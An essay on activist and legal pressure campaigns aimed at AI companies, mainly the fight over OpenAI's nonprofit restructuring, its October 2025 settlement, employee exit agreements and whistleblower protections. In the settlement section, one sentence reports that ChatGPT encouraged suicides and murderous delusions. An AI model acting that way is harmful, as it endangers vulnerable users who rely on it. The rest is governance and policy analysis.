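# Corporate pressure campaigns targeting AI companies

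## What a corporate pressure campaign is

A corporate pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a specific company change its conduct by harming it, or threatening to, without waiting for a new law. The harm may be bad publicity, lost customers, staff resignations or an investigation. American labour unions developed the method in the 1970s, and environmental, consumer and animal welfare groups later adopted it. Since 2018, when Google employees protested against a contract with the US military, people have also used it against companies that develop artificial intelligence. They have written public letters, petitioned state attorneys general, organised boycotts and protests, complained to regulators and put resolutions to shareholders.

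*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) describes a campaign as having three parts: a demand, a reward that the activists promise if the target complies, and a harm that they threaten if it refuses. The reward is usually just an end to the attacks, perhaps with some public praise, but it matters because a company that expects the attacks to continue whatever it does has little reason to comply.

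### Lobbying, friendly advice and private politics

Pressure campaigners try to change a company's practices by targeting the company itself, whereas lobbyists try to get a legislature or ministry to change the rules for every firm in an industry. Baron (2016) writes in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* that many activists in the United States stopped working through government and took on companies directly after the 1970s wave of social regulation. Michael Brune, then head of the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, said that its members felt they "could create more democracy in the marketplace than in the government".

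Corporate pressure campaigns are an example of what Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, called private politics, meaning conflicts that people fight and resolve without relying on the law or the government. These conflicts are political because people are trying to impose their will on others. Baron modelled four parts of such a conflict: the competition between the activist and the firm for public support, consumers' decisions about whether to join a boycott, the bargaining to end it, and the private arrangement that governs the dispute from then on. In later work, he added that activists can threaten far more firms than they have the means to target, and that many of those firms change their practices in advance to avoid trouble. A campaign's largest effect may therefore be at companies that nobody campaigned against, which makes it harder to judge how much credit campaigners deserve.

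Baron (2012), in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, distinguishes confrontational activists, who demand a change and threaten harm, from cooperative ones, who use their expertise to find changes that would benefit the firm or who lend it legitimacy. Pressure campaigns are confrontational. The Environmental Defense Fund took the cooperative approach with Walmart. It began working on the retailer's environmental footprint in 2005 and two years later opened an office in Walmart's home town of Bentonville, Arkansas.

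Groups that advise a company gain when other groups threaten it, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models this effect and reports an online game about internet privacy in which people played it out. An aggressive group, Stryker, threatened two advertising technology firms with a hacking campaign. A cooperative group, PrivacyPlus, could shield one of them by endorsing it. The more harm Stryker could do, the more the firms offered PrivacyPlus for its endorsement, and the players on PrivacyPlus's side gave Stryker resources to increase the threat. The game was meant to measure the model's assumptions and was not offered as a test of the model. How people behave in invented roles is also weak evidence about real negotiations. Real groups sometimes switch roles. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked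 with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then fell out with it in 2009 over how to slaughter chickens and attacked its image.

Some of the most important AI campaigns only partly fit Baron's definition. An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who enforces consumer law and supervises charities. People who petition one want a single firm to change, as in private politics, rather than a new law, but they rely on the state's power to bring about that change. Such petitions are therefore a mixed form. OpenAI (2025) said that it decided to leave its nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Complaints to regulators are mixed in the same way. In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, described a letter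 from their coalition of more than 50 organisations, EyesOnOpenAI, to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. They called on the commission to pause OpenAI's planned listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company disclosed the risks in its governance.

Who gains from private politics may depend on whether a regulator is active. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a theoretical model in which firms without an active regulator regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to avoid public rules, and private politics then benefits the firms and harms the activists. If the model is right, a voluntary promise from an AI company is worth least to its critics when a law is close.

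### The parts of a campaign

Campaigners begin with an ask, the specific action they demand. An ask is useful if outsiders can see whether the company has done it. For example, they can see whether a company published a safety report before releasing a model, but a company can agree to "take safety seriously" without changing anything it does.

The target is the company that could end the campaign by meeting its demand. Campaigners often also press a secondary target, such as a supplier, customer, investor or app store, that can influence the main target. When the American clothing and textile workers' union fought the textile maker J.P. Stevens in the late 1970s, it put pressure on firms that did business with Stevens. Baron explains that some companies are too hard to hurt directly but are vulnerable through the businesses that supply them or sell their goods. AI companies rent computing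 power, raise money from investors, sell to other businesses and reach phones through Apple's and Google's app stores, so campaigners have many secondary targets to choose from.

Escalation means increasing pressure on the target step by step. The fullest description is in *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts* (2019), for which the communication scholar Chelsea Woods interviewed people from 21 activist organisations and examined 60 of their campaigns against 48 corporations. Nineteen of the 21 said their organisations want to talk to a company before they go public. Only a handful reported that companies agree to meet at that stage; most described token replies. The groups then start with inexpensive tactics such as reports, social media posts, petitions and mass emails, followed by leaflets and advertisements, then protests and the delivery of petitions at headquarters. Some go on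 to blockades and other civil disobedience, and some finally turn to lawsuits, regulators and legislation. They save stronger tactics for later because they expect the company to refuse and need something left to threaten.

Much of a campaign's effect seems to come from publicity. One of Woods's interviewees recalled that after years of pressure on Johnson & Johnson over chemicals in baby products, the company replied within an hour of hearing from an Associated Press reporter. All of this comes from activists, who have reason to present themselves as willing to talk. Woods also began looking for groups by searching the web for words like "boycott" and "protest", which probably turned up the noisier ones.

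A deadline lets the company know when to expect the next step. It also sets the date by which the company must keep a promise. Without one, a company can leave a promise unfulfilled for years without quite breaking it. Campaigns sometimes use the date of a company event, such as an annual meeting, a product launch or, in the case of the letter about OpenAI, a stock market listing.

After a company makes a promise, someone has to check whether it keeps it. Campaigners tend to celebrate the promise and move on, and the company knows this. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, tried to avoid that mistake. After OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the coalition published five indicators to track over the following year, to see whether OpenAI was treating its new structure as a means to its charitable mission.

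### The companies

Most of the targets are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a nonprofit. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. At the restructuring the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, so it could sell its whole equity stake and still choose the board, as Aguilar and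 Bracy point out. The stake and related share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public, the news agency AP (2026) reported.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and is also a public benefit corporation. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised in June.

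SpaceX is also an AI company. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Five months later xAI took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), but the older name remains in common use.

Google DeepMind, a division of Google, builds the Gemini models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. So does Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own models. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing to businesses and governments, including armies. It could be targeted directly, or as a secondary target because of its stake in OpenAI. AI is only one of several businesses for these three companies, so a boycott of a single chatbot would barely reduce their income.

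### What campaigners want

The narrowest demands are for disclosure. Campaigners ask a company to publish a safety report with each new model, or to say whether it followed its safety framework, the rules it has published for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to any it finds. Other demands are to undo something specific. Campaigners have wanted OpenAI to release former employees from agreements not to criticise it, Google and Microsoft to drop military contracts, and xAI to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. The fight over OpenAI's restructuring was larger because it concerned who would control the company. The broadest demand comes from protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI, which want developers to stop building more capable general-purpose AI altogether.

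Meeting a demand for disclosure takes a company some staff time and causes it some embarrassment. To stop building better models, it would have to give up the product it exists to sell while its competitors carried on, and no boycott or protest so far has threatened a loss that large. The people making these demands also disagree about the goal. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab, interviewed in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, thinks the climate movement's mix of tactics works because its members agree on an overall goal. Some critics of AI companies want them to build the technology more carefully and others want them not to build it, so a concession that satisfies one group can look like a distraction to the other.

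### Five levels of concession

A concession is a change in a company's words, rules, contracts or conduct towards what campaigners asked for. Counting concessions as if they were all alike would flatter the companies, and the campaigners too. The campaigner Tyler Johnston warns in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that it is easy to push companies into doing more to look better when the aim was for them to be better. Five levels help to tell these apart. Take a demand that a developer publish a safety report with every new model:

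1. Words: an executive says in public that the company will do it.
2. Written policy: the company puts the commitment into its published rules, which it can rewrite whenever it likes.
3. Binding obligation: the company signs a contract or a settlement, or accepts a legal condition, that somebody outside it can enforce.
4. Verified conduct: the reports appear, and an outsider with enough access confirms that they match the tests the company ran.
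5. Conduct that lasts: the company is still publishing them years later, after the campaigners have moved on and when a report might delay a profitable launch.

OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control shows how a concession can move up the levels. In May 2025 it was a public statement. By late October it was a binding obligation in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), under which the nonprofit keeps control and oversight of the business as long as it holds the Class N stock. The memorandum does not settle whether the Foundation uses that control, which is a matter for the fourth level.

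Companies do not always move through the levels in order. A firm may quietly change what it does without ever writing a policy, perhaps because it does not want to encourage the next campaign. The levels also measure only how firm a concession is, so a binding commitment on a trivial issue can rank above a vague statement on a very important one. A high level does not show that campaigners caused the change. That is the separate problem of attribution, which means judging how much of a concession the company would have made anyway. The fifth level takes years to reach, and most of the campaigns against AI companies date from 2024 or later, so few of their results have had time to reach it.

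## The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to take its business out of its nonprofit's control. For the next ten months former employees, law professors and California charities tried to stop it, mainly by petitioning the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the end the nonprofit kept part of its control, and OpenAI removed the limits on what its investors could earn.

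### What OpenAI wanted to change

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it built in protections for the mission. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary directly, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors could earn up to a cap of at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

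On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional shares in return. Its for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been rich but would have had no more say over OpenAI's technology than any other minority shareholder. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

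Investors had reportedly disliked the nonprofit's power since November 2023, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Some investors had set deadlines for the restructuring. The Japanese investor SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

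### Why two attorneys general could block it

An American charity may use its assets only for its stated purpose. Members of the public generally cannot sue when directors break this rule, so the state attorney general acts for them. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over it. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets under a statute that also covers out-of-state charities doing business in California.

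The Delaware Supreme Court had held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. They exceed their legal powers if their actions pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose. The restructuring plan therefore had to serve OpenAI's own mission, and it was not enough for OpenAI to show that the plan was good for business or would pay for many good works.

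An attorney general could have hurt OpenAI without winning a lawsuit, because a long one would have run past the investors' deadlines. Few companies' critics have access to this kind of leverage, but only two elected officials held it, and campaigners could only ask them to use it. Jennings had already opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news reports of a conversion and more than two months before OpenAI published its plan.

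### Two petitions with different aims

California charities made the first organised request for Bonta to act. In January 2025 the San Francisco Foundation, LatinoProsperity and other groups asked him to take legal action, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). On 9 April the coalition, with about 60 members, filed a formal petition. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reports that Bonta was obliged to respond and was already investigating OpenAI.

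They modeled their demands on what California did in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and regulators made them put the full value of their charitable assets into independent foundations. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) sets out the case for doing the same to OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had moved its staff and work into the for-profit subsidiary, which was lawful only because the nonprofit's board stayed in clear control. The petitioners argued that the events of November 2023 had shown that the board lacked this control in practice, since people with a financial interest in the company had overturned the board's decision and replaced directors who put the mission first. They wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and transfer them to nonprofits independent of OpenAI.

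The second group, Not For Private Gain, wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped organise the letter. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, as did the AI researcher Stuart Russell and law professors including Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk. Three signatories were Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

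Not For Private Gain (2025) began from the point that OpenAI's legal purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said as much himself. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and had listed the features that did so. The plan put most of them at risk. The signatories counted six safeguards:

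- profit ranks below the mission;
- OpenAI's leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce;
- investors' profits have a cap;
- most of the board is independent;
- AGI itself belongs to the nonprofit;
- OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and help it instead, a promise in its charter known as "stop and assist".

They then argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. In their view, a charity that wants AGI to go well can do more by running one of the leading AI companies than by holding a large sum of money, and OpenAI did not propose to spend the money on making AGI safe. They compared the plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

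OpenAI's main defence was that it had to raise money on normal terms to keep up with its rivals, and had to keep up to have any influence over AGI. The signatories replied that this assumes humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before its competitors did. They listed reasons to doubt that, including reports of rushed safety testing. OpenAI's legal duty to the public was what most distinguished it from its competitors, and the plan would end that duty. I find this argument persuasive against the December plan, but less so against a plan that keeps part of the duty, as OpenAI's next one did.

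Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company, while the California coalition wanted the nonprofit's wealth placed beyond the company's control. OpenAI could meet the first demand, at least partly, without paying anyone.

### The reversal and the argument over control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was dropping both the plan to end nonprofit control and the profit caps. In a letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies".

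Many people treated the reversal as a victory for public pressure. But Obsolete reported that SoftBank's finance chief told investors "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. The California coalition was not satisfied. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, still wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to a separate public trust.

A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained to the attorneys general why nonprofit "control" resolved so little. Under the old operating agreement, the people running the business had to put the mission first. Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to weigh it against shareholders' interests, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit fired a director for choosing profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice. The nonprofit would also go from managing the business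 to voting on its directors. The attorneys general would have less oversight too, because they supervise charities but not the decisions of public benefit corporations. Only large shareholders can sue such a corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and the campaigners knew of no reported case in which any had.

They asked that the new company's founding document make the mission the directors' primary duty. They also wanted the nonprofit to have powers as strong as its old ones, including the power to fire directors and executives, or some other independent means of enforcing that duty.

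OpenAI's lawyers answered the California coalition's April petition in a 15 May letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They spent much of it denying that OpenAI had misused charitable property. They said that the nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the for-profit, and that it had received fair value, by an independent valuation, for what it transferred in 2019. They cited Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, as another charity that owns a business. They also argued that the health care cases did not apply, because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting into anything and the statute in those cases covered only health facilities.

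The lawyers also accused the petitioners of misdescribing the plan, but the description was accurate when the petitioners wrote it, four weeks before OpenAI changed the plan. The lawyers named Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, nearly twenty times and suggested that OpenAI's critics were repeating competitors' arguments. OpenAI later used Musk's case to subpoena several campaign groups.

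In the letter, the lawyers confirmed two points that mattered more than its polemics. The nonprofit could remove the new company's directors at any time and for any reason, which press reports had described as undecided. Those directors would also have to balance the mission against other interests, which was Not For Private Gain's main objection. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI needed to restructure because many potential investors had refused to invest under the existing structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who signed the April letter, disputed this, arguing that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money.

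### The October settlement

Neither attorney general sued. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, they wrote to OpenAI's board that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to make its products safe. On 27 October OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, and on 28 October Delaware issued a statement of no objection to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in these documents. The most important ones concern safety decisions, the committee that makes them and the choice of directors.

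Directors of the new company may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The memorandum bars them from weighing "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and OpenAI had to write the rule into the company's certificate of incorporation. The campaigners had asked for a broader version of this rule in May. The directors can balance the mission against profit in every other decision, and Not For Private Gain regretted that this includes lobbying. The rule's effect will depend largely on what counts as a safety issue. It covers everything the safety committee decides, but directors could argue that the budget for safety research, for instance, is an ordinary business matter.

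The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand extra precautions or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receive the same information as its directors. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, a board resolution had already granted the committee's powers in September 2024. The campaigners and officials secured the committee's place in the nonprofit and a requirement that OpenAI notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The committee consists of part-time directors, so its power to stop a release is of little use without staff who understand the models.

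Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but the other shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or give other shares a vote on directors. The nonprofit's rights come with its Class N stock, which its own board may decide to give up.

Other commitments help the attorneys general monitor OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report at least annually on its progress towards the mission. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its rights, and it pays for any experts the attorney general hires to examine the deal. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on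 their duties in each role, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to give.

| Issue | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | What campaigners asked for | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors put first | Balance the mission with shareholders' and others' interests | The mission above everything else | Only the mission in safety and security decisions; balance elsewhere |
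| Nonprofit's control | The rights of a minority shareholder | Powers as strong as before | Appoints all directors, can remove them, and can stop a model's release |
| Attorneys general's oversight | None over the business | A duty to the mission that they can enforce | Oversight of how the nonprofit uses its powers, and of the 20 commitments |
| Independent directors | No commitment | A majority with no personal interest in the for-profit | A majority, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
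| Caps on investors' profits | Not mentioned; press reports expected removal | Keep them | Gone |
| Ownership of AGI | Not mentioned | The nonprofit or a similar body | No right for the nonprofit to own or govern it |
| Promise to stop and assist | Not mentioned | Keep it | The company adopts the charter containing it, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's wealth | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | Full independent valuation, then transfer to independent charities (California coalition) | 26% of the equity, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares; OpenAI's nonprofit keeps it |

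In its comparison, Not For Private Gain slightly overstates the first gain. The group wrote that OpenAI had not committed in December 2024 to making the mission the new company's public benefit goal, but OpenAI had said in its announcement that it would. The real gain was the rule that puts the mission above profit in matters of safety.

### A large improvement and a real loss

Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the outcome with. The outcome is much better for the nonprofit than the December plan,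 but clearly worse than the arrangement it had on paper from 2019, which gave it sole control and did not let shareholders remove anybody.

It is unclear how much that old control mattered in practice. The board used it decisively once, to fire Altman, and then had to take him back. The new structure gives the attorneys general more specific promises to enforce than the old one did, and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

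The settlement's main weakness is that the nonprofit and company boards had the same members, except for Kolter, when the restructuring closed. Nonprofit directors who wanted to discipline the company's directors would mostly have been disciplining themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought this less serious than it looks, because nonprofit directors still owe a legal duty to the mission and an attorney general can act if they neglect it. That is true, but it would take a determined attorney general to prove in court which role a director had in mind when voting.

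The independence of the company's board was also in doubt. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* counted eight directors, including Altman. Two watchdog groups had documented possible conflicts of interest for three of the others, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its success. The board had nonetheless classed those three as independent, as the memorandum allows.

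The nonprofit's stake grew from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, largely because OpenAI had become so much more valuable. The old profit caps would have given the nonprofit nearly all of OpenAI's profit, but only if the company became enormously profitable. In exchange for giving up the caps, the nonprofit received the right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Neither the number of shares nor the details of the caps were public, so outsiders could not work out how much the nonprofit had given up. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit now gains if OpenAI grows quickly, even though its committee is supposed to stop dangerous releases.

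The attorneys general might have won more in court. Legal experts repeatedly told Obsolete that the law required OpenAI to show that the restructuring would advance its mission. But OpenAI had some leverage. Its executives had reportedly discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed, although Altman later said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave. The memorandum opens with clauses about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is to keep the headquarters there.

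### Who or what changed OpenAI's mind

State officials and campaigners both claim to have influenced events. OpenAI credited civic leaders and the attorneys general for its May reversal, which the Delaware Department of Justice attributed to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The California coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, describes itself as one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation.

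The dates support the officials' account. Jennings opened her review before either group of campaigners had written to anyone. The coalition's claim about California is more plausible, because the coalition first wrote to Bonta in January 2025, but by then Musk's lawsuit was drawing attention to the same issue.

Of the other possible causes, Musk's pressure on OpenAI is the hardest to account for because it took several forms at once. He sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed the mission for which he had given it money. The judge indicated that she could block the restructuring if he had standing to sue. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join the case because it did not see how the suit served the public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Reuters). Musk also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February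 2025. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but it gave critics a figure to use in arguing about what the nonprofit's control was worth.

The bid may also have given OpenAI a selfish reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain acknowledged this in a footnote to its November statement. OpenAI was therefore considering something close to the concession that campaigners are best known for winning two months before the April petition and letter. SoftBank's reaction suggests that OpenAI also gave up little by making the concession.

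I think the attorneys general did most to force the reversal, Musk made it harder for OpenAI to hold out, and the campaigners probably had more influence on the final terms. In May OpenAI was proposing an ordinary public benefit corporation with a controlling nonprofit. By October the company's certificate contained a limited version of the clause that Not For Private Gain had requested. The attorneys general also made the company adopt the charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners had listed the charter's promise to stop and assist among their six safeguards. This suggests that they influenced the terms but doesn't prove it, because Jennings's office could well have reached the same terms without help. She had hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis, and by her account she had focused on the primacy of the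 safety mission from the start.

### The commitments in 2026

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk vowed to appeal. The verdict was based on a three-year time limit, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The attorneys general had also settled without testing that question in court.

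On 6 May, before the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit his agreement, citing evidence from the trial. The coalition said that testimony and documents showed OpenAI's leaders judging its structure by what they stood to gain personally. It also argued that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked the board. It asked for a review of whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments, and for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's planned share sale, which the company has since postponed.

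Such a request has a legal basis. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and left out nothing material. If OpenAI withheld material facts, as the coalition suspects, he would have grounds to reopen the matter. Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee that the coalition has also asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chip company Cerebras, which the coalition regards as self-dealing by senior executives. Because the coalition is not a party to the memorandum, it is again asking an elected official to act, as it did in January 2025.

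The memorandum also requires at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. The agreement sets no penalty for missing that date or breaking any other commitment. Bonta would have to take any dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

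## Employee letters and resignations over safety, 2024 to 2026

In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the company's restructuring. A year earlier, some of them could have lost their shares for signing, because OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it. Former staff got those terms removed in 2024. In 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic days before several chief executives called for slower AI development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

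Employees have two kinds of leverage that outsiders lack. They know what happens inside the company, and AI companies compete hard to hire and keep them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

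When the article came out, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, had just resigned, and Leike had written publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

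The cause of this concession, press exposure, is unusually clear. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had noticed the wording about a month earlier, but it did not tell former staff they were free to speak until the press exposed the terms. OpenAI also gave up little. It said it had never used the clause, and a company that needs to recruit researchers had little to gain by defending it. Former employees can rely on the written release in court, so this concession became a binding obligation faster than any other described so far.

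The pressure also had some effect on other companies. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, although nobody had organised a campaign against it over this. The same month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

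### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law. They wanted AI companies to make four commitments:

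- to have no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding vested pay;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

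OpenAI had already met most of the demand about criticism and pay before the letter appeared, and it had introduced an anonymous reporting line in April 2024. The letter therefore did not cause either change, although Kokotajlo and others who had helped expose the exit agreements signed it.

OpenAI's reporting line meets only part of the demand for an anonymous channel. In the latest version of its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) said it has no access to the data that would identify an anonymous user. Reports go to its own compliance team, which decides whether to pass a safety concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy provides no line to an independent expert organisation. Outside the European Union, it does not list former employees among the people it covers.

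OpenAI has become somewhat more accepting of open criticism. Its staff may report to any public authority without telling the company first, and its policy promises to protect them from retaliation. Some also criticise the industry under their own names, as in the 2026 statement described below. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. In a summary published with it, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees may reveal trade secrets only through legally protected disclosures, and cited national security. The signatories had accepted that trade secrets should ordinarily be protected, but they wanted an exception as a last resort, which OpenAI has not granted.

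OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, a three-page document released in October 2024. The January 2026 version ran to 13 pages. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had sent the recommendations to OpenAI, which replied that it was already revising the policy. At that point, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing.

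### What SB 53 added

California made some of these protections law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began in early 2025 as a bill mainly about whistleblowers. Legislators later added rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power over them, and may not punish them for reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. An employee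 who wins in court can recover legal fees.

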